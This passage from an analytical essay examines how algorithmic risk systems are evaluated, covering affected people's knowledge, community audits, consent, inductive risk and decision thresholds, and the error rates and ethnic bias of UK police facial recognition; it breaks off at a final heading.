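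The two cases still support a modest version of the argument from knowledge. A claimant knows whether she lied about her income as soon as she is accused. One denial proves little, because guilty people also deny fraud, but a sudden rise in denials is early and easily gathered evidence that somebody should test the system. Like the sheep farmers, claimants also knew how a plan would work in practice. Anyone who had stopped claiming benefits could have told the agency that she no longer checked her account.

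### What a record of scandals leaves out

Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because they failed. Kersing observes that the public usually learns of benefit recipients' experiences only after critical reports or scandals in the media. Researchers who rely on such cases will overestimate how often affected people's objections are right.

Suppose that 100 agencies introduce screening systems, and ten of the systems are seriously faulty. The people affected object to all ten, and also to 45 of the 90 sound ones, so they are right about 10 of the 55 systems they object to, or 18%. If only the faulty systems lead to public inquiries, anyone who looks only at the inquiries will think the objectors were right every time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate them, a researcher would have to choose a set of systems before knowing how they turned out, record every objection,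 and then test every system.

The same record also misses harm that nobody complains about. Kersing notes that benefit recipients often don't know that a municipality is collecting and using their data. A system that attracts no complaints may be working well, or the people it harms may not know it exists.

Affected people can also be right that there is a problem but mistaken about its cause. Many Cumbrian farmers believed that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant, and some thought none of it came from Chernobyl. Scientists rejected this because of the ratio between two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster. The ratio would be about ten to one in old material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. The scientists said that the samples matched Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there.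 The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site.

Both sides had been too confident. Wynne found that the farmers suspected Sellafield mainly because of the secrecy about the 1957 fire. That secrecy was a good reason to distrust official assurances, but it wasn't evidence of where the caesium had come from. Similarly, a claimant can know that a debt is false without knowing whether the fault lies in the tax data, the formula or a clerk's typing. Her evidence is strongest on what happened to her, and an evaluator is usually better placed to find out why.

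### Audits led by communities

Some organisations try to combine these strengths by having affected people help run an audit. *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, 2025) describes the method of the Eticas Foundation, which investigates algorithms from outside the companies and agencies that use them. Auditors and community groups choose a system together, agree on what to test, collect data and draft recommendations.

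Eticas audited RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, helped find interviewees and conducted interviews. Prisoners were the people least aware that the system existed. Prison staff said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its risk levels. Analyzing the scores alone would have revealed neither problem, and the second matters for safety because human review adds little protection if the reviewer never disagrees.

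In two other audits, the community groups mainly provided access to people or information. One group recruited people with Down syndrome to test an insurer's tool that estimates age, smoking status and body mass from a person's face. The other supplied the locations of Roma settlements, which official records often omit, so that Eticas could investigate whether ride-hailing apps treat those areas differently.

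Community members contributed less to the technical testing. Eticas used statistics to assess RisCanvi's predictions, and in its approach to methods such as reviewing source code, community members only advise and observe. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues promote the method they describe, and they don't compare it with an ordinary audit of the same system. Their examples make it plausible that community groups find things other auditors would miss, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

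In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied a related question by asking 110 people without technical expertise to assess descriptions of government AI systems and say which groups each system might harm. Each participant assessed up to three of 13 systems, and the researchers compared the answers with their own lists of vulnerable groups. In 81.5% of responses, the participant named at least one listed group. On average, participants identified 51.6% of the listed groups.

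The overlap varied widely by group and by system. Participants named race and national origin at least 86% of the time when they were listed, but gender only 50% of the time, age 43% and parental status 29%. Everyone identified a listed group for a housing programme, compared with 29.6% for a system that evaluates educational content. Participants also rated systems as riskier when the researchers considered them more harmful, but only by 0.14 points for each additional point on the researchers' five-point severity scale.

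The study does not establish that affected people notice half of what experts notice. Its participants were online survey workers, and most had probably never faced the systems they were judging. They had also watched a video about AI bias and seen sample answers from a fictional social worker, which may have suggested which groups to name. The researchers coded the expert list themselves and counted any group not on it, such as veterans, as an error, even if they had overlooked that group themselves. Jackson and colleagues show that briefly trained members of the public can make sensible but incomplete assessments. They did not test knowledge that comes from living under a system, which is what the argument from knowledge is about.

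People with that knowledge are hard to find. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had involved users in testing. The practitioners struggled to recruit people with the relevant identities and experience. They also warned that a majority vote among users could hide the bias an audit was looking for, since a fault that affects a small group will seem unimportant to everyone else.

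These audits can also start too late. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit may certify an unjust policy if it begins after an institution has chosen what the system should predict. They want affected communities to have standing to influence that choice before the system is in use. Transplant patients gave an early warning of this kind about the score that ranks people waiting for a liver. But a right to influence what the system predicts is more than a way of collecting information, so justifying it requires the argument from consent.

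### The argument from consent

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Exposing someone to a serious risk wrongs her unless there is a justification that respects her as a separate person.
2. A large enough benefit to other people is not such a justification by itself.
3. She must also have had a say in whether to run the risk.
4. An accurate estimate of the risk doesn't give her one.
5. So a correct safety verdict is not enough to entitle an agency to use a risky system on people who had no say.

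The main dispute is about the second premise. One common way to judge a risk is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results for everybody. *Risk Ethics* points out that this method lets a large enough gain for one person justify any loss to another. It also makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for your own benefit and imposing the same risk on somebody else. The imaginary housing-benefit tool catches 240 false claims and sends investigators to 485 honest people. If those are the only effects that matter, the tool passes as long as the benefit of catching one false claim outweighs the harm of just over two wrongful investigations, whether or not any of the 485 people agreed to this.

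Giving people a say does not always make decisions more cautious. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* describes Delaney, an AIDS activist who had earlier taken part in a drug trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because of such side effects, but Delaney thought the cure justified the damage. He wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth taking.

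The obvious objection is that one person's veto could block benefits to everyone else. If each of 10,000 housing claimants had to agree, a single refusal would stop the tool. The problem extends far beyond AI, because almost everything people do, including driving to work, puts somebody at risk without permission. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to defend a right against being put at risk without permission. The right could apply only to risks above a certain threshold, or people could be allowed to infringe it if they pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless somebody can give an adequate account of the threshold. For an AI system, setting that threshold would reopen the dispute about how much risk is acceptable.

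A veto isn't neutral either, because it leaves in place an old process that perhaps nobody consented to. If one patient had vetoed Kaiser's alert system, ward patients would have kept facing the higher death rate that Escobar and colleagues found without it.

A weaker version of the argument withstands these objections better. It lets an agency override the right, but only if the risk is part of a fair arrangement that also benefits the person exposed to it. Kaiser's system comes close to meeting that condition, since any ward patient who might suffer from a false alert might also be saved by a correct one. Robodebt did not come close, because an honest recipient faced the risk of a false debt and gained almost nothing when the government recovered money from someone else.

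This version still needs a way for people to have a say. A vote among claimants would prevent one person from blocking everyone, but people the system rarely flags could outvote those it flags often. A representative council, like the one that objected to Amsterdam's welfare algorithm, can give more attention to a minority, but its members must be able to speak for people they may never have met. Both arrangements also depend on people knowing that the system exists, and the prisoners RisCanvi scored were the least likely to know.

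## The case for splitting the decision between experts and the public

One compromise is to have experts estimate a system's risks and a public process decide which are acceptable. This uses evaluators' skill at measuring rates and gives the people at risk a say, as the argument from consent requires. For the housing-benefit tool, a statistician would report, at each decision threshold, how many false claims the city would catch and how many honest people it would investigate. A council that included claimants would then choose the threshold.

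### Analysis and deliberation

The simplest way to split the decision is to start the public process after the experts have finished. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, argued against this order in *Understanding Risk* (1996). The committee distinguished analysis, in which experts use rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which people discuss an issue, try to persuade one another and reach a decision. It wanted the two to alternate from the start. Officials, experts and affected people would discuss what to study, analysts would study it, and the results would prompt more discussion and perhaps more study.

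Analysts who start alone may answer a question that the objectors aren't asking. In East Liverpool, Ohio, experts assessed the risks of a hazardous waste incinerator before, during and after its construction. Test burns meant to reduce the uncertainty made the controversy worse. Some neighbours distrusted the whole process for a reason that a more precise estimate of the emissions would not have addressed. They thought the tests would come too late, after so much money had been spent on the plant that the government could not refuse it, whatever the results.

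Deliberation can also change what analysts measure. In 1992 and 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency negotiated with interested parties over limits on chlorine by-products in drinking water. Some parties wanted to consider other disinfectants, and the negotiators realised they knew too little about the untreated water in different regions to judge the risk. They agreed on provisional limits, a rule requiring large suppliers to collect the missing data, and a plan to reconsider the limits a few years later.

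The committee gave three reasons for involving the public. Two are close to the arguments from consent and from knowledge. The third is that taking part may reduce conflict and lead people to trust the decision. This reason is weaker, because people can come to trust an unsafe system. The committee also insisted that analysis can't settle trade-offs, such as whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is worse than a 15% risk for each of two people.

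There is little evidence on how well the method works. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the committee's examples and that there was no clear definition of success. The committee also accepted that people had legitimate concerns about practicality, and expected most decisions to need relatively little of this effort.

### Whose expertise counts for which question

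If affected people join the discussion from the start, somebody has to decide how much weight their views carry on technical points. Sociologists had shown that people without scientific qualifications sometimes have relevant expertise, but had not explained where participation in technical decisions should stop. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) proposed that anyone with specialist knowledge of the matter, certified or not, should contribute to the technical side, while everyone with a stake should contribute to the political side. Under their proposal, scientists working outside their specialism count as ordinary citizens.

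Under this rule, the Cumbrian farmers belonged on the technical side because they understood hill sheep, and this would have been true even if their own flocks had been safe. Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise" for such knowledge, because the farmers were a small group of experts without certificates. An experienced caseworker likewise has a claim to join the technical discussion of a fraud-detection tool, while an eminent physicist does not.

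Collins and Evans also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who do that work. The farmers and the government scientists each had contributory expertise. Combining their knowledge required only one side to learn to talk to the other, and the scientists could have done it. If the specialists won't learn, Collins and Evans suggest that someone who understands both sides should represent the uncertified experts. A claimants' group might therefore need its own statistician. A third kind, referred expertise, comes from having done similar work in another field, and it helps the manager of a large scientific project direct specialists whose work she could not do herself.

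The rule helps least when people disagree about which experience is relevant. Collins and Evans exclude astrology but admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to make this choice in general. An agency and its claimants may disagree, for example, about whether years of living on benefits make someone an expert on a fraud tool. The rule also assumes that the technical side can be separated from the political one, which some philosophers of science deny.

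### How much evidence is enough

The main objection to the split is that evaluators make value choices while doing the technical work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim is called inductive risk.

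Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the housing-benefit tool flags honest members of a minority more often than its overall rate of 5%. She has records for only 50 of them, and the tool flagged five, or 10%. If the true rate were 5%, chance would produce five or more flags about one time in ten. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability is below one in 20, so she reports no significant difference. With a cut-off of one in five, she would have reported a possible problem. The usual cut-off puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm, as the National Academies committee also pointed out.

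In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists also take inductive risks earlier, when they choose methods and classify data. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, with different results. In 1990 seven pathologists assembled by a contractor at the paper industry's request could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review.

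A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless risks leaving the public unprotected, while calling them all cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would not have removed this choice, because most of the borderline cases were in rats given the two higher doses, and the pathologists could recognise those slides by the visible liver damage.

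In Douglas's view, values affect how much evidence scientists should demand, given the consequences of an error, but wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it.

### Jeffrey's reply and the decision threshold

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch for both uses will be wrong about one of them, but if she reports the probability that it is safe, a vet and a doctor can each make the right decision.

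Jeffrey's proposal suits a tool that estimates a probability for each case. He used the standard rule that a rational person chooses the action with the best expected result. Let *p* be the probability that a claim contains a false statement, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a false positive (investigating an honest claimant) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative (missing a false claim). If correct decisions cost nothing, then

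expected cost of flagging the claim = (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>

expected cost of leaving it alone = *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>

Flagging is better when *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub> is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Adding *p* × *C*<sub>FP</sub> to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the decision threshold:

flag the claim if *p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

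An agency that considers a missed false claim four times as bad as a wrongful investigation has an investigation threshold of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. For claimants with the opposite weighting, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Among 100 claims that each have a 0.3 probability of being false, about 30 are false and 70 are honest.

| | Cost of flagging all 100 | Cost of flagging none | Better choice |
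|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30 × 4 = 120 | Flag them |
| Claimants | 70 × 4 = 280 | 30 × 1 = 30 | Leave them alone |

Both sides use the same model and accept every measured fact about it, but one side accepts a claim when its probability reaches 0.2 and the other only when it reaches 0.8. They therefore disagree about every claim in between. More accurate probabilities would not change either threshold, so they could reduce the disagreement only by moving claims out of that range.

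We can use the same formula to work out what an existing threshold implies. Kaiser's warning system sends an alert when a patient's estimated risk reaches 8%. If that threshold minimises expected harm, a missed patient must be about 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, since 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. Kaiser's developers may not have chosen the threshold this way, but nurses and managers could discuss whether that ratio is about right. They could also change the threshold later, as British police did when they reversed a change to their face-matching threshold.

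The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 30 of every 100 claims scored 0.3 are false. It also adds up losses across different people, which conflicts with the argument from consent.

### Choices hidden in the probability

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Hatchwell has since defended Jeffrey's position in *Individual values and inductive risk*, while *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the UN's climate panel, which takes care to state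 its uncertainty, has not escaped the problem.

Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists have already taken inductive risks by the time a result reaches its users, who can't see those risks. An official who receives only a tumour count can't tell how the pathologists voted on the borderline slides, so can't correct for their votes.

The probabilities in the housing-benefit example depend on similar choices. Suppose 60 of the 240 false claims caught at the middle threshold came from people who had misunderstood a question about who lived with them. The tester would find that 67% of the tool's flags are wrong if she counts these claims as false statements, and 75% if she counts them as honest mistakes. A model trained with them labelled as honest mistakes would also tend to give such claims lower probabilities. Claimants who accept that a claim has a probability of 0.3 have therefore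 also accepted someone's definition of a false statement, perhaps without knowing it.

*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes several audits of real systems that involved choices of this kind. One concerned COMPAS, the score that ProPublica analysed. It predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again and charged, not whether he will be convicted. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, an accurate prediction of arrest will overstate that group's offending.

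Another was the audit of pymetrics, whose hiring software scores applicants on psychological games. The auditors checked it against the four-fifths rule, a guideline American regulators use to look for discrimination. Under the rule, each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The auditors compared men with women, and ethnic groups with one another, but not combinations such as Black women, who can fall below the 80% threshold even when the software passes both of those comparisons. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and 50%, 60%, 60% and 40% of them pass. Then 55% of men and 50% of women pass, as do 55% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, so the software meets the rule on both comparisons. But the pass rate for Black women is two-thirds of the rate for white women and Black men.

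The auditors explained that enforcing the rule for combined groups, such as Black women, could mean choosing a less accurate model, and that the relevant regulators did not recognise such groups. Geiger and colleagues reply that some other jurisdictions prohibit this kind of discrimination, and that the American guidance also treats the apparent exclusion of a subgroup as a possible sign of it. How much accuracy to give up to protect Black women is a question about acceptable risk, which the compromise would send to a public process. In this case, the auditors and the company settled it when they agreed what to test.

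### Which choices an evaluator can hand over

Splitting the decision works best for choices that come after the measurement. An evaluator can report the errors at every decision threshold and let a council choose the threshold. The evaluator can also report the measured difference between two groups, with its margin of error, and let the council decide how much evidence of harm is enough to stop using the tool.

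An evaluator can reveal some of her earlier choices by reporting the results both ways. The tester could publish both the 67% and the 75%, and the pathologists could have listed the borderline slides separately. This works only for choices the evaluator notices, and only when there are few of them. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible versions of the results, and she also has to use judgment to select which ones to show.

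Other choices are hard or impossible to undo because they determine what data exist. If nobody recorded why a claimant gave a wrong answer, no later analysis can separate fraud from misunderstanding. This is the best argument for the National Academies' version of the compromise, in which affected people help decide what to measure. Collins and Evans's distinction helps identify whom to ask, such as caseworkers and former claimants, who are likely to know which honest mistakes look like fraud. If these people join only when the results are ready, they can still choose a threshold, but they can't get data that nobody collected.

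## Police facial recognition: whether both sides measure the same error

British police forces and their critics have argued for years about how often facial recognition is wrong. A 2026 trial at London railway stations had an error rate of 0.0002% by one measure and 100% by another. Both figures are correct, because each is the same single mistake divided by a different total. Other disputes are harder to resolve. In one, police chiefs raised a decision threshold because the software was biased, then reversed the change because officers were getting fewer leads.

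### From a face to a match

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live recognition looks for wanted people in a crowd. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British forces scanned 8.6 million faces this way in one year, up from 4.7 million the year before. The process has five steps:

1. Officers compile a watchlist of photographs, mostly taken in custody.
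2. A camera films passers-by, and software converts each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features.
3. The software compares the template with those of the watchlist photographs and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score reaches the decision threshold, the software sends an alert.
5. An officer compares the images with the person in the street and decides whether to speak to them.

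Retrospective recognition starts after a crime, with a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a doorbell camera. Software compares it with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. The main British tool searches about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. A trained operator examines the results and passes any likely match to the investigating officer.

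A mistake in live recognition affects a passer-by, while one in a retrospective search can also affect someone who was nowhere near the crime but whose photograph police took after an earlier arrest.

A similarity score of 0.64 doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person, so police can't work out a threshold directly from how much harm each kind of error does, as the imaginary housing-benefit agency could.

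### One alert in half a million faces

British Transport Police, who guard the railways, began testing live facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial cost about £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026), that match was the only alert, so the trial had a "100% fail rate".

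The campaigners were giving the false alert share, which was 100% because the only alert was wrong. The false positive rate is one wrong flag among roughly 500,000 people who should not have been flagged, or 0.0002%.

British Transport Police's information for passengers confuses the two measures. It says that, in the experience of the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, about 1 in 230,000 "recognitions" is incorrect. The figure must refer to faces scanned, because the Met counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Taken literally, however, the passenger information means that officers can trust almost every alert.

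A single alert provides very little information about the false alert share. Even if only one alert in 20 were wrong in the long run, a trial with one alert would have a 5% chance of recording a false alert share of 100%. The false positive rate is better established. With one error in 500,000 scans, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is only about 1 in 90,000.

Two other deployments show how much the measures can differ. The Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert among more than 470,000 people, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 173 arrests. In Western Australia, police finished a five-month trial in October 2026 and reported an error rate of 0.00065%.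 Civil Liberties Australia disputed how they calculated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026).

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests from matches | False positive rate | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London stations | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | about 1 in 500,000 | 100% |
| Croydon | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 1 in 470,000 | under 1% |
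| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 | about 1 in 153,000 | at most 7% |

The last column assumes that each arrest followed a separate correct alert. The Croydon figures also come from the force that ran the cameras. Statewatch objects in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that outsiders cannot check them while the full evaluation is unpublished.

The stations and Croydon had almost the same false positive rate, so the difference between 100% and under 1% must come from how many wanted people the cameras detected. The transport police used a threshold of 0.64. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) found that, at this setting, the software recognised watchlisted people on 79% of their walks past the camera. If it did as well at the stations, it was about 400,000 times as likely to flag a watchlisted person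 as anyone else. This likelihood ratio is 2 to 6 for the American court scores that Pollanen studied. With a ratio of 400,000, half the alerts would be right even if only one passer-by in 400,000 were on the watchlist.

So the trial's 100% is poor evidence that the software confuses faces. More likely, hardly anyone on the list walked past. The transport police had limited the list to people their own force was looking for over serious offences. The cameras may also have missed some people who were looking down at their phones, which Mansfield had told his volunteers not to do.

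The trial's low false positive rate doesn't show that the cameras were worth having, because a camera that never sends an alert has a false positive rate of zero. Jaffer quotes the force in *Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout* as saying that officers made 13 arrests during these operations, none of them because of a facial match, and that crime fell. The force attributes the fall to its broader policing and the extra officers.

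### The Met and its reviewers in 2019

An earlier dispute over the same two measures involved more alerts. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, academics at the University of Essex, observed six of the Met's trials of live facial recognition and published an independent review in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they analysed, officers dismissed 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks confirmed eight of the matches and showed that 14 were wrong.

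News reports concluded that the system was wrong 81% of the time, because only eight of the 42 alerts proved correct. That figure counts the alerts for the four people who disappeared as errors. If all four were correct matches, 71% of the alerts were false. The Met replied that the system made a mistake about once in every 1,000 faces.

These figures are compatible too. Mansfield reports that the earlier software recognised about 72% of watchlisted people and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of everyone else. If one passer-by in 3,000 had been on the watchlist, about 81% of the alerts would have been wrong at those rates.

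The reviewers' count also measured how well officers judged the alerts, which the Met's figure did not. Officers considered 26 of the alerts credible, and 14 of the 22 they managed to check were wrong. If all 16 alerts they dismissed were false, officers caught about half of the false alerts (16 of at least 30).

### Testing live recognition on volunteers

The Met and South Wales Police commissioned Mansfield's study from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The study tested NEC's NeoFace, newer software that the transport police also later used. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly from agencies that supply film extras, walked past police cameras among the crowds at five real deployments. Mansfield's team later ran the video through the software to compare faces with about 178,000 custody photographs, which showed equal numbers of men and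 women from each of three ethnic groups.

Every real watchlist was far shorter. The team used that many photographs to get enough false matches to compare groups, then scaled the error rates down to match a list of 10,000.

| Decision threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | False positive rate, list of 10,000 | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
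|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | below 0.004% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The last three columns count volunteers matched to at least one wrong photograph in the full set of 178,000. Black volunteers made 29% of the walks, but at a threshold of 0.56 they were two-thirds of those falsely matched. At 0.60, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, and recommended using that threshold or higher. But only six people were falsely matched, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

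Another result was even closer to the cut-off for statistical significance. With slightly different settings at 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%. The probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance was 0.051. Mansfield had set the cut-off at 0.05 in advance, so he reported no significant difference and judged the system "equitable" in this respect. A slightly looser cut-off would have reversed his verdict. Missed recognitions like these would let a wanted Black woman walk past rather than lead police to stop an innocent one.

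Averages also hide differences between individuals. At a threshold of 0.62, the only two false matches came from the same volunteer. In a separate test with still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five people in the database, and the researchers could not explain why. An average risk of 1 in 6,000 may therefore mean that a few people are stopped repeatedly while most face almost no risk.

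The Met now uses a threshold of 0.64 at many deployments, and its live results support the low false positive rate. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. But eight of the 10 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

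Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, at least eight of 10 false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, it would happen about once in 2,400 times. The Met may have used a different comparison, but a small sample alone doesn't make a pattern insignificant.

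### The database search and its threshold

The software behind the Police National Database comes from another company, Cognitec. In the laboratory's test, it returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used, provided that person was in the database. The problem was what it returned when the person was not there. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), at a lower threshold the false positive rates were:

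- 0.04% for white subjects
- 4.0% for Asian subjects
- 5.5% for Black subjects
- 9.9% for Black women

At that setting, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database would return a false match. For Black men the rate was 0.4%. The combined figure of 5.5% therefore hides how high the rate was for Black women, much as pymetrics' separate checks on sex and ethnicity could have hidden a low pass rate for Black women.

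The Home Office published these results in December 2025 and said it had acted on them. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, revealed from internal documents that police chiefs had known about the bias for over a year. The laboratory's review had shown them in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

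It also reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit. The following month the council reversed the change. The council and the Home Office later refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, was not part of this decision. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

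The 56% and 14% figures include every search that returned a face, right or wrong, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the tool lost three-quarters of its value. At 25,000 searches a month, it would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. If nearly all of those matches were wrong, the higher threshold saved officers' time and spared innocent people from suspicion, but if most were right, it made offenders harder to identify.

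The laboratory's figure of over 99% covers only searches for people who are in the database, and police usually don't know whether a suspect is, so the figure doesn't settle this. Forces could have taken a few hundred searches that returned matches only at the lower threshold and checked how many of the suggested people turned out to be the suspect. Wilding and Boffey report no such count. The forces had evidence that they were getting fewer leads, which doesn't show that they were solving fewer crimes.

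The trade-off was also partly a result of old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when the company had reached 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. If so, the police chiefs did not have to choose between reducing bias and getting leads.

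The episode also shows how leaving measurement to experts and choices to the public can fail. The evaluators measured the bias and warned the people in charge. The system's users then chose the threshold in private, without involving those more exposed to its mistakes.

### How much human review protects people

The police and the Home Office mainly argue that software never decides anything by itself. An operator and an investigating officer must both examine a possible match from the database and look for other evidence before they act on it. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. The Met also says that no false alert from live recognition has led to an arrest.

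A wrong match that an operator rejects in a few seconds does little harm, so the 9.9% figure is not the rate at which police question innocent Black women. But the laboratory tested the software without the operators who review its results, so the laboratory's reports can't show how many of the software's mistakes operators catch. The best count here is from 2019, when officers caught about half, though they were judging live alerts in a crowd and had much less time than an operator at a desk.

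The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weaker evidence than it sounds. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match. An innocent person may also never learn that a face search led officers to her. More cases have come to light in the United States, where the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody for an assault he did not commit. These nine cases don't give an error rate, and American procedures may be looser, but in each case an officer made the arrest despite the mistaken match.

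The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the safeguards and expected the inspection to begin by March 2026. A useful inspection would include searches with known answers in operators' normal work and record how often they accept a wrong match, broken down by ethnicity and sex.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. In December 2025, the department planned to test the algorithm in operation in early 2026. By November 2026, it was promising that forces could begin to introduce the algorithm in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

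The ministry describes the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias". The test behind this claim, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), found no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale. Outside that range, the algorithm's accuracy differed between groups. At a much higher threshold, for example, it found 95.3% of the Black men who were in the database and 90.2% of the Black women. The system's fairness will therefore depend on police choosing a suitable threshold and keeping to it, which they did not do in 2024.

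The test database was also much smaller than the police one. It held about 180,000 photographs, while police search about 19 million, and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in its database. If it ran about as many for people who were not, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.09%. Under Mansfield's scaling rule, the rate is proportional to the size of the database, so it could be as high as 9% in a database 100 times larger.

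That is an upper limit, not a prediction, and police could lower the risk by choosing a threshold near the top of the range. Real pictures of suspects may also be worse than the volunteers' photographs, which were mostly sharp and well framed. The laboratory says that image quality may require a different threshold. The new algorithm looks much better than the old one, but the Home Office still needs to test it on the full database with the kind of pictures police submit.

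### What more evidence could settle

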